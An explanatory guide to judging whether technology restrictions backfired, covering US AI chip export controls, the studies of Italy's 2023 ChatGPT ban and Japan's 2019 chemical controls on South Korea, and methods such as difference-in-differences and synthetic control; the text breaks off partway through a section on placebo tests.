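# How to Judge Whether a Technology Restriction Backfired

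## What it means to say a restriction backfired

A technology restriction is a rule that limits who may sell, buy or use a technology. Some restrictions apply at home, as when a regulator orders a company to take a chatbot offline. Others are export controls, which ban or require a licence for selling certain goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Critics often say that such restrictions backfire, for instance because a ban on selling a chip pushes the buyer to build one, while defenders say that they work. Both are claims about cause and effect. Economists have methods for testing such claims, though the methods suit some restrictions far better than others.

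The argument over chips intensified again in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centres outside China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, describes the two camps. The AI company Anthropic and many China hawks think that the American lead in computing power matters most in the next few years, as AI begins to speed up its own development, and that slow enforcement gives the lead away. The other camp, led by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, argues that tighter controls would only push China to become self-reliant sooner and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American hardware.

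Both camps could be right about the facts they stress. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in the *Straits Times* article *Jensen Huang is back* both that the new rules would probably slow the development of Chinese AI models and that China was pushing harder to make its own chips. Whether the rules backfire depends on their purpose and on what would have happened without them.

### Four claims under one word

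People who call a restriction a failure may mean that it had costs, such as lost sales, delayed projects, or money spent on compliance. Nearly every restriction has them, and even one that achieves everything its makers wanted can be expensive. To establish these costs, an analyst has to check that sales, for example, would not have fallen anyway, but does not need to know what the restriction was for.

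People who say a restriction backfired may mean that it missed its aim. Showing this requires an aim clear enough to check and a measure of the current situation. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, stated a clear aim when Huang testified on 3 December 2026. If advanced chips are going to China, Scott said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). By that standard the controls have fallen short. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang publicly admitted for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts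 of electricity.

In the strict sense, a restriction backfires when it leads to a worse outcome, judged by its own aim, than there would have been without it. Suppose that 100,000 chips would reach a country if there were no control. If a control lets 60,000 through, it has fallen short of its aim but has still kept out 40,000 chips. If the control alarms buyers into stocking up through middlemen, and 110,000 chips arrive, it has backfired. To show this, a researcher has to estimate how many chips would have arrived without the control, accurately enough that the difference of 10,000 is not just error.

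The broadest claim is that a restriction's total harm exceeded its total benefit, which can be true even if the restriction achieved its aim. Testing this claim requires converting every effect on everyone who counts, intended or not, to a common unit and adding them up. Much of that depends on values. For example, no data set can show how many dollars in lost exports a year's delay in a rival's military AI is worth.

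Writers easily shift from one of these claims to another. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Daniel Castro (2026) starts from a definite aim, preserving the American lead in AI and semiconductors. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters. He then mentions attempts by Chinese military bodies to get Nvidia chips (a possible missed aim), the revenue that American firms are losing (a cost), and the growth of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips (a possible backfire). Only Huawei's growth bears on the title, and Castro's conclusion about it is conditional. If the controls speed up a self-sustaining Chinese industry, he argues, the result will probably be a stronger competitor. Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, asks whether the controls serve the global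 public interest, a question about total harm and benefit, and then calls them "visibly backfiring".

Disagreement about a restriction's aim causes as much trouble as disagreement about the facts. Huang told the same committee in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the US is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. If Chinese firms stopped buying Nvidia chips and used Huawei's instead, that would be a defeat by Huang's principle but not by Scott's, because no American chips would be going to China. The strict definition of backfire uses the aim the government gave when it imposed the restriction. If officials gave several aims, a researcher has to test each one separately.

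### The outcome nobody sees

Economists write the effect of a policy as a difference between two outcomes for the same country, firm or person. If Y(1) is the outcome with the restriction and Y(0) the outcome without it, then

effect of the restriction = Y(1) − Y(0).

If a restriction is meant to reduce an outcome, such as the number of chips arriving, a positive effect on that outcome is a backfire. Nobody can observe the effect directly because a country either has the restriction or does not, so only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, as Athey and Imbens (2016) explain in *The State of Applied Econometrics*. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers estimate the missing outcome, Y(0), called the counterfactual, usually from other units not under the restriction.

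A randomised experiment makes a policy's effect easy to estimate, because chance alone decides who gets the policy and the two groups are alike on average. Governments instead aim export controls at the countries and industries that worry them most, which tend to be the ones already advancing fast. Athey and Imbens describe the same problem for minimum wages. States that choose a high minimum differ from states that choose a low one, for example in cost of living, so a plain comparison of employment in the two groups mixes the effect of the wage with the effects of those other differences.

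Much of the evidence that both camps use describes only Y(1), the outcome with the controls in place. This is true of Huawei's growth and the improvement in Chinese models, and also of the evidence that China trails. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, quote Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, who said that "export controls are working" and that Chinese technology was years behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and trails by about four years. We cannot tell from the size of that gap how the controls affected it. Somala and Bye get closer to the controls' effect when they explain that the controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so Huawei's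 manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can.

It helps to ask what would have happened without the controls. Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips, so China as a whole would very probably have more computing power. Huawei would have had better machines but also a much stronger competitor for its customers, and it is hard to say which would have mattered more. The controls may therefore have both strengthened Huawei and weakened Chinese AI. Whether they backfired depends again on their aim.

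"Without the controls" is also ambiguous, because a researcher could compare the present with a world that never had chip controls, or with one that kept the 2022 rules unchanged, and get different answers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) lists the licence requirements of 2022, President Trump's statement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US received 25% of the proceeds, and a January 2026 rule under which officials review such sales case by case. The November 2026 rule then tightened access again. Even without the 2022 rules, there would have been some fear of controls, because the US had already cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American chips in April 2018.

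### Causing something, or causing it sooner

Suppose a country's firms would produce a competitive chip in 2030 under a ban and in 2034 without one. A researcher who looks in 2032 finds a chip that exists only because of the ban. A researcher who looks in 2036 finds no difference, since the chip would exist either way. Both are correct. The ban brought the chip forward by four years, and saying that it "created" the chip omits that the firms would have produced it anyway.

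Most backfire claims about China are claims about speed. Liu and colleagues quote the analyst Dan Wang, who concluded that "On net, American restrictions have accelerated China's innovation drive". "Accelerated" implies that the drive was already under way, so the claim should include an estimate of how many years the restrictions saved China, but such claims seldom do. How bad a four-year acceleration would be depends on which of the two camps in Washington is right about AI. Four years may decide the competition if AI is about to give the leader a decisive advantage, but may mean only some lost market share if AI progress is gradual.

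A restriction's effect can also reverse over time. A country that loses its supplier is usually worse off at first, since the factories that might replace the supplier do not exist yet. Castro accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects but argues that delay is different from strategic success, so in that argument the backfire would come mostly in the future. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that earlier American controls had set back Chinese makers of memory chips and designers of smartphone chips, but left open how long the setbacks would last. A claim of backfire therefore needs a date, because otherwise a critic can always answer evidence of a present delay by predicting a future acceleration.

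### Comparing changes

The most common way to estimate a counterfactual from other units is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted group over the same period. Suppose a government bans exports of one kind of industrial sensor to a neighbouring country, where some firms had been importing that sensor and others a similar one that the ban doesn't cover. A researcher calculates the average number of patents per firm in each group in the year before the ban and again two years later.

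| Firms that had imported | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the banned sensor | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| the spared sensor | 14 | 22 | +8 |

Somebody who looks only at the firms that lost their sensor will say that the ban added 12 patents per firm. Somebody who looks only at the later year will say 10, the gap between 32 and 22. The first figure credits the ban with growth that the other firms had too. The second credits it with a lead of 6 patents that existed before the ban. Difference-in-differences removes both:

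(32 − 20) − (22 − 14) = 4.

The implied counterfactual is 28 patents, the starting 20 plus the 8 that the spared firms gained. This figure assumes that without the ban, both groups would have gained the same number of patents. No one can verify that assumption because it concerns Y(0), the outcome without the ban, but several tests can reveal when it is probably false.

The first thing to look for is a pre-trend, a difference between the groups' trends before the restriction. If the firms with the banned sensor were already pulling ahead by two patents a year, two more years of that trend would produce the whole effect of 4, and the ban would have done nothing.

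Anticipation is a change in behaviour before the restriction takes effect. Firms that expect a ban may hire researchers early, which raises the "before" figure and hides part of the ban's effect. They may also stockpile, which makes the ban look harmless for a while. According to CSIS, the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology in 2019, when no significant American control applied to the company.

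A spillover is an effect of the restriction on the comparison group. If unrestricted firms patent more because they fear they will be restricted next, the estimated effect on patenting is too small. If they patent less because they lose engineers to the restricted firms, the estimate is too large.

In a placebo test, the researcher runs the same calculation where no restriction happened, for instance by pretending that the ban came five years earlier. If such runs regularly produce effects of 4 patents, the 4 in the table is weak evidence. Athey and Imbens classify placebo tests as "supplementary analyses," which are meant to show whether the main estimate is credible.

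The method needs a restriction that applied to some products or firms but not others, and such restrictions are rare. Liu and colleagues found one in a 2007 US rule on exports to China, because officials had dropped some products from the list between the draft and the final version. A control that covers a whole country's access to a technology leaves no unaffected group to compare against, so researchers have to build the comparison from elsewhere, for example with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of unrestricted countries or industries.

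### What to take out and what to leave in

Suppose the researcher learns that the firms with the banned sensor also received state grants, and that the grants account for 3 of the 4 extra patents. Whether the researcher should adjust for them, which would leave an effect of 1 patent, depends on why the government awarded the grants.

If the grants were in the budget before anyone thought of a ban, and the firms would have received them anyway, they are a confounder, meaning another cause of the outcome that is also linked to the restriction. They are linked here because both governments took an interest in the same industry. The 3 patents that came from the grants would have appeared without the ban, so they belong in the counterfactual, and the true effect of the ban is 1 patent. But if the government created the grants because of the ban, they are a mediator, meaning a step through which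 the ban affected the outcome. Without the ban there would have been no grants and no extra patents, so the effect is 4, and a researcher who subtracts the patents that came from the grants will underestimate it by 3.

The table is the same in both cases, so any regression on it gives the same result. Telling them apart requires evidence such as when officials drafted the scheme, how much money they set aside at each stage and what reason they gave. Often a government already had a plan and then enlarged it, and only the enlargement counts as an effect of the restriction. China's support for its chip industry is an example because self-sufficiency was official policy well before 2018, but CSIS also found significant changes in policy after the ZTE ban.

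A response provoked by a restriction adds to a backfire only if it produces something. CSIS judged the evidence strong that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic suppliers more, but added that wanting them more is different from getting them sooner. The restriction has to increase the desire for domestic suppliers, that desire has to lead to funding, and the funding has to produce working machines. Speeches are good evidence of the first step but very little evidence of the last.

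Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much the mediator could matter. For each of two American policies, Goujon and Reynolds estimated the 2030 ratio of computing power installed in the US to the total available to Chinese firms. They also varied how fast Chinese chip production grows.

| American policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
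| Robust enforcement of controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| A transactional approach, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

In either column of the table, tight controls leave the US further ahead, but that comparison assumes American policy doesn't affect Chinese production. Huang's camp says tight controls would make it grow fast. If that is entirely right, and production would grow slowly without them, the right comparison is between tight controls with fast growth and looser controls with slow growth. The ratio is 5 to 1 in both cases. So if slow and fast growth mean the same thing under both policies, the controls would be useless by 2030 on this measure, but not harmful. A backfire would have to show up after 2030, or in something other than the ratio, such as the leverage that comes from a customer's dependence.

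### How sure one has to be

A finding in an economics journal has to meet a strict standard because other researchers will build on it. By convention, researchers report an effect only if a result at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty when there was no effect. Referees also want to see checks on pre-trends and placebo tests. This standard guards against false alarms but not misses, so a study that finds no significant backfire, especially a small study, has not shown that there was none.

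An official who is thinking of repealing a restriction cannot wait for that standard, since to keep the restriction is also a decision. What the official needs is a probability and a view of the stakes. Let p be the probability that the restriction is backfiring, H the harm from keeping it if it is, and B the benefit lost by repealing it if it is in fact working. Repeal has the better expected result when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which is the same as

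p > B / (B + H).

If H is 30 and B is 10, in whatever unit the official uses, repeal makes sense when the probability that the restriction backfired is above 25%. If H is 10 and B is 30, the official should want to be more than 75% sure before repealing. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about repeal because they assign different values to H and B.

H should include only the harm that repeal would stop. A restriction may have backfired years ago by spurring the growth of a rival industry that would remain even after repeal. Castro notes that when the US has eased its restrictions, Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers. If that opposition continues, a past backfire is a weaker reason for repeal than one might expect, though it is still a reason to hesitate before imposing another control.

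Someone forecasting the effect of a new restriction has no outcomes to analyse. A forecast made with 60% confidence can be useful if the forecaster states that probability and names a quantity and a date, so that others can check it. Rhodium Group's estimate that robust enforcement would double the American advantage in computing power to 12 to 1 in 2027 includes a quantity and a date, but it is conditional on a policy the US may never carry out. Past cases help a forecaster only as far as they resemble the new one. CSIS lists conditions to compare, including the complexity of the technology, how advanced the target country already is and how well governments enforce the rules. A careful study of the 2007 rule is some evidence about AI chips, but its value depends on those conditions at least as much as on the precision of its estimates.

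## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban: conflicting estimates of one event

People in Italy lost access to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, four months after its release, and regained it on 28 April. Economists have used those four weeks to estimate the chatbot's value to Italian programmers and companies. By one estimate programmers' output fell by about 50%, by another it fell by 6.4%, and by a third it rose among less experienced programmers. The estimates differ because the researchers measured different things and made different comparisons.

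### An order about data

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces the ban to 20 March, when OpenAI paused ChatGPT because of a flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information for about nine hours. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done about this, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

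The order concerned data, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian internet addresses. It reopened the service after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to their data being used in training.

### One Italy

Most people who use an AI tool chose to, and they differ from the people who didn't, for instance in skill or motivation. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that an abrupt loss of access largely avoids this selection problem, because everybody in the country loses the tool on the same day.

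The ban had other advantages for researchers. No press article had warned of it, so programmers and investors had no time to prepare. The Garante acted over privacy, not because Italian programmers were doing unusually well or badly. Neighbouring countries under the same EU privacy law kept the chatbot and can serve as a comparison. Since access returned after four weeks, researchers can also check whether an apparent effect disappeared when the ban ended.

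The weakness is that only one country had a ban. Even if a study follows thousands of Italian programmers, a school holiday or strike in Italy can affect many of them at once, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the ban's. All the studies of programmers described below calculate their margins of error as if each person were an independent observation. Those margins reflect how much the result might change with a different sample of people, but not how much the gap between Italy and France changes in an ordinary week.

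### Three studies of programmers

The studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub keeps a public record of each commit (a saved change to the code), pull request (a proposed change that a project's owner can accept, or "merge") and release (a finished version for others to download). Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the earliest estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. They later replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion.

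| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | about 8,200 | about 36,400 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Window for the main result | two working days before and two after | four working days before and four after | eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban, four weeks after |
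| Outcome | whether a user published a release that day | whether a user completed any of several kinds of work that day | commits, pull requests and new projects per week |
| Result | down about 50% among users who listed an employer or other organisation, with no difference after two days | no significant change overall; up about 8% among less experienced users | down 6.4% overall; down 15.2% among the newest users |

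Bonabi and colleagues had the largest sample, but their productivity estimate uses only part of it. They matched Italian users with similar foreign ones, and their method could not use people whose activity never varied. That left 298,632 user-weeks, equivalent to about 18,700 people observed for sixteen weeks.

### How a dozen people became 50%

The 50% figure refers only to releases. On an average day, 2.4% of the users who listed an organisation published one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the ban halved this, lowering it by 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italian users had listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day, for two days. The margin of error for the drop runs from about a tenth to nine tenths of the usual rate.

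Total activity and two broader measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation. The same calculation for actions in which ChatGPT is no help, such as editing a project's wiki, also showed no effect. That counts against a general disturbance in Italy, though such actions are rare enough that a modest disturbance could go unnoticed. The paper's abstract says output fell by around 50%, which is not a fair summary, because the evidence supports only a fall of uncertain size in releases by some users for two days.

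In the 2024 paper a release is just one of several actions that count as output, and the authors no longer report it separately.

### The week before Easter

Kreitmeir and Raschky split their larger sample into accounts opened before 2017 and accounts opened since. On an average day 23.4% of the newer users completed some work, and the ban appeared to raise that share by 1.9 percentage points. They attribute the increase to errors that ChatGPT often made when writing code in 2023 and that beginners couldn't recognise. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time.

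The explanation is plausible, but Easter complicates the comparison. The study compared 27–30 March with 3–6 April, and Easter Sunday was 9 April. It left out Good Friday as a public holiday in all four countries, although Good Friday is an ordinary working day in Italy and most of France. It kept the Thursday, which is a holiday in much of Spain. If Spanish programmers stopped work earlier than Italians, Italy would look busier with or without a ban. Spain alone doesn't explain the result, which held when the study dropped each comparison country in turn. But Italians may also differ from their neighbours in how they work before Easter.

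The paper includes a placebo test on the week before Easter 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist. Output among less experienced Italians appeared to rise by 1.6 points that week, compared with 1.9 after the 2023 ban. For all users together, the placebo effect was 1.1 points and the real one 0.6. The paper treats the placebo results as reassuring because they were not statistically significant. But the 2022 sample was smaller and its margins of error were wide, so the test can't rule out an Easter effect as large as the whole finding.

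Their strongest result is for "quality", which they define as the share of a user's closed pull requests that project owners had merged. Among less experienced users it rose by 1.2 points from an average of 2.6%. The average is low because the measure is zero on every day when a user closed no pull request. A rise mostly means that more people had something merged that day, which doesn't necessarily mean their code was better. In the week before the ban, the measure had fallen by 0.6 points in Italy relative to the other countries, so part of the later rise may be a return to normal.

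The estimate also depends on the method. Kreitmeir and Raschky let Italy and the comparison countries each follow their own straight-line trend over the eight days. Without that adjustment, the overall effect doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 points and becomes clearly significant, which would suggest that the ban made Italian programmers in general more active. Eight days is a very short period for judging a trend, and there is no obvious way to decide which version is right.

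### Many tests on one event

The 2024 paper's main results are forty estimates, covering ten outcomes for each of four overlapping groups of users. If the ban had had no effect, about four would still be significant at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. Eleven were, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. After correction for the number of tests, two results remained significant at the usual 5% level, both about merged code from less experienced users. The rise in output was not significant at that level after the correction.

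Each correction covers only one paper, but many researchers have studied the same four weeks. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used the ban to study how many reviews shoppers write, and Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, looked for signs of it in internet censorship data. The more outcomes researchers test on one event, the more false positives they will find, and papers without a significant result are harder to publish.

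### What a longer window changes

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to measure a tool's effect on software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. They also adjusted for the number of working days in each country each week. The length of the window doesn't explain their disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky, though, because Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 8.7% in the first week of the ban alone, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in four days of that week.

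One real difference is the period each team compared that week with. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the four working days before the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues used eight weeks. Bonabi and colleagues' week-by-week estimates show that Italian output, relative to France and Portugal, was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it. These differences are not individually significant, but they raise the baseline. Averaging the weekly estimates reproduces the published fall of 6.4%, while comparing the ban with only the four weeks before it gives a fall of about 4%.

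The effect also varied from week to week. Compared with the last week before the ban, output was down by about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The first week led up to Easter, and the fourth included 25 April, a national holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. It fell on a Tuesday, so many Italians probably took the Monday off as well, which the adjustment for working days would not capture.

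Italian output was back to its pre-ban level in the four weeks after access returned on 28 April, which gives some support to a real effect. The newest quarter of users had the largest loss and the weakest recovery, with output down 15.2% during the ban and still down 8.5% afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues think the ban disrupted beginners' work for longer, but the same pattern would appear if new Italian accounts were becoming less active for some other reason, such as the university calendar.

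Their other main findings are weaker. Use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. They also report that access to ChatGPT raised "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban. The 9.6% is the difference between the weeks after the ban and the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods.

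### Counting people or counting work

A yes-or-no outcome is the same for a day with one commit as for a day with fifty. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis with counts and again found a rise among less experienced users, so that change alone doesn't reverse their result.

The two studies also analysed counts differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky used logarithms, which give less weight to changes among large numbers. On their scale, a programmer who goes from one commit to none loses about 0.69, and one who goes from 100 commits to 80 loses only 0.22. Bonabi and colleagues used a method that follows the total number of actions, so the 20 lost commits weigh twenty times as much as the single one. Activity on GitHub is very unequal (Italian users averaged about 6 actions a week, with a standard deviation of 17), so a few very busy people can shape the total. If the ban slowed some busy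 programmers but slightly increased the number of casual ones who were active, the two methods could give opposite signs, and both would be right. Nobody has run both methods on the same data.

The teams also define inexperience differently, but this can't explain their conflicting results. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced half should include nearly all of Bonabi and colleagues' newest quarter and many of the middle group. The newest quarter did much worse during the ban and the middle group showed no significant change, so combining them wouldn't produce a rise.

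### Who actually lost access

All these estimates measure the effect of the block, which is smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT if people found ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Milan appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, the index of Google searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher in Italy than in the control. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

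The search data don't measure VPN use, and they cover everybody in Italy, not just programmers. But searches surged on the first working day of the ban, which undermines a check by Bonabi and colleagues. They looked separately at the first week because they assumed that few people would have had a VPN by then.

Programmers could also switch to other tools, such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type and stayed available throughout the ban. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They considered these falls similar, and the margins of error overlap, but a smaller fall in the fully supported languages is what one would expect if some people had switched to Copilot.

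The teams disagree about whether rival chatbots were available during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same month for Bard. If those dates are right, Italians had fewer substitutes than Kreitmeir and Raschky assumed. Either way, some of the "banned" group kept using AI, which would usually pull an estimate towards zero but wouldn't turn a fall into a rise.

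### From share prices to analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the stock-market performance of 228 listed Italian companies with that of 228 companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They classed companies as exposed to ChatGPT if they worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services. During the ban, exposed companies outside Italy did 4.7 points better than other companies there, while exposed companies in Italy did about 4 points worse. The difference is the 8.7% reported in the study. More than half of it comes from the stronger performance of exposed companies outside Italy, which counts as an effect of the ban only if exposed Italian companies would otherwise have benefited too.

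An 8.7% loss in value is hard to believe as the effect of a month without a chatbot. For a company worth fifteen times its annual profit, it equals about 1.3 years of profit. Investors might have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation, and the paper suggests a similar explanation for why the exposed shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But the shares would also have failed to recover if something other than the ban had pushed them down. A simpler comparison of exposed and other Italian companies showed a gap of 1.5% after three days and 5.5% by the end of the ban, so most of the loss came well after the news. The 8.7% estimate also gives larger companies more weight, so trouble at one big Italian telecoms operator, for instance, could have moved the result.

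The paper does include useful checks. Exposed companies did not do unusually badly when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022, so they don't seem to suffer more from bad national news in general. The result also held with only British companies as the comparison, which matters because regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced investigations of ChatGPT in April. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant effect.

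The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), doesn't mention the fall in company value in its abstract. The abstract mainly reports that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. It also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened.

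Comparing Italian analysts with others who cover the same company is a better design, because news about the company reaches both groups. The working paper also used software that detects AI-written text to show that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. None of the GitHub studies could observe who had been using ChatGPT. Some doubt remains because the paper compared April with January to March, and Italian analysts may take more time off in April.

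Jeremy Bertomeu, the lead author, had by then drawn a much broader conclusion in public. In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where he teaches, he said that regulators should rely on cost-benefit analysis and public input, and that "our data demonstrate what can go wrong when regulators skip these fundamental steps." The article leads with the 8.7% figure, and its headline says that the ban hurt the Italian economy, which goes beyond the study's finding of no significant change in the market as a whole.

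Kreitmeir and Raschky's policy advice did not depend much on their results. In 2023 they found that output fell. In 2024 they found that it rose for less experienced users and did not change significantly overall. They ended both papers by urging policymakers to "consider the potential economic cost of digital technology bans before imposing them".

### The side nobody measured

None of these studies measured what the ban did for privacy, so they can't support a full cost-benefit analysis. They also can't show that it backfired in the strict sense, because the Garante aimed to protect personal data, not to raise programmers' output. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), a conference paper, describes how OpenAI restored access once it had met the Garante's demands. This suggests the ban worked, though OpenAI might have made some of the same changes without it, under pressure from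 other European regulators or after its own data leak. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* criticizes the Garante's reasoning, arguing that the regulator failed to understand what is distinctive about generative models. That criticism could be correct even if the ban did a lot for privacy.

The ban could have harmed privacy. Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN routed their traffic through another company, and OpenAI may have treated them as users from another country. To test this, a researcher would need to know how many people used VPNs this way, what they typed and what happened to the data.

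Comparing Italy with its neighbours would not show whether the Italian order improved privacy, because OpenAI announced the new rights for users across Europe. A researcher might find no difference in privacy between Italy and France after April 2023, even if the order had improved it in both.

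## Japan's 2019 controls on chip chemicals for South Korea: how synthetic control works

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that, from 4 July, its companies would need a separate government licence for each contract to sell three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Until then, a single bulk licence had covered many shipments. The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for printing circuits on them; and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic. According to CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that specialises in trade controls, Japan also said that day it would take South Korea off its "white list" of trusted trading partners.

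Japan's economy ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in Korea's handling of the chemicals, which have both military and civilian uses. News media mostly described the rule as retaliation for a 2018 decision by Korea's Supreme Court, which ordered several Japanese companies to pay compensation for forced labour during the Second World War. Japan insisted that a 1965 treaty had settled the matter.

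The usual verdict is that the controls hurt Japanese suppliers and pushed South Korea to make the chemicals itself. In *Assessment of the Impact of Tightening of Export Control against South Korea*, Todo warned early on that they would harm Japan too, citing a Korean institute's estimate that a 30% shortage of chip materials would cut South Korea's GDP by 2.2% and Japan's by 0.04%. The usual verdict is about trade, but the ministry's stated aim was to keep the chemicals out of the wrong hands. The studies below can test the claim about trade, but none measured whether more of the chemicals reached the wrong hands, which would be a backfire in the strict sense.

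Only South Korea faced the rule, so the result depends heavily on what a researcher compares it with. Abadie (2021) argues in *Using Synthetic Controls* that a combination of unaffected units often resembles the affected one better than any single unit does. Synthetic control uses a formula to choose that combination. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country.

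### Building the comparison

Suppose a country starts requiring licences to export a coating to its neighbour. The neighbour also buys a solvent, a resin and a dye from the same country, and the rule doesn't cover them. These three are the donor pool. The table shows the neighbour's imports in millions of dollars, for four quarters before the rule and two after.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 (rule) | Q6 (rule) |
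|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coating | 21 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 17 | 15 |
| Solvent | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Resin | 30 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 28 |
| Dye | 37 | 41 | 35 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Synthetic coating | 20 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Gap | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −6 | −8 |

Call the coating unit 1 and the donors units 2, 3 and 4. Y(j, t) is the value for unit j in quarter t, and w(j) is the weight on donor j. The researcher picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible, using only the quarters before the rule:

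sum over t = 1 to 4 of [Y(1, t) − w(2)Y(2, t) − w(3)Y(3, t) − w(4)Y(4, t)]²

No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one. Here the best choice is half solvent, half resin and no dye, which gives the synthetic coating in the table. The estimated effect in each later quarter is the gap:

effect(t) = Y(1, t) − w(2)Y(2, t) − w(3)Y(3, t) − w(4)Y(4, t).

The average effect is a fall of 7 in imports of the coating. A simple before-and-after comparison would give a fall of only 5, from an average of 21 to 16. The estimated effect is larger because the synthetic coating rises to 23, which suggests that imports would have grown without the rule.

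In Abadie's general version, the researcher can also match other characteristics, such as prices or income, and give more importance to those that predict the outcome best. The limits on the weights prevent extrapolation by keeping a synthetic control between its highest and lowest donors. A reader can also see which donors make it up.

### Is the gap unusual?

To judge a gap of 7, researchers usually run a placebo test on every donor. They pretend the rule applied to the resin, build a synthetic resin from all the other units (including the coating), and do the same for the dye and the solvent.

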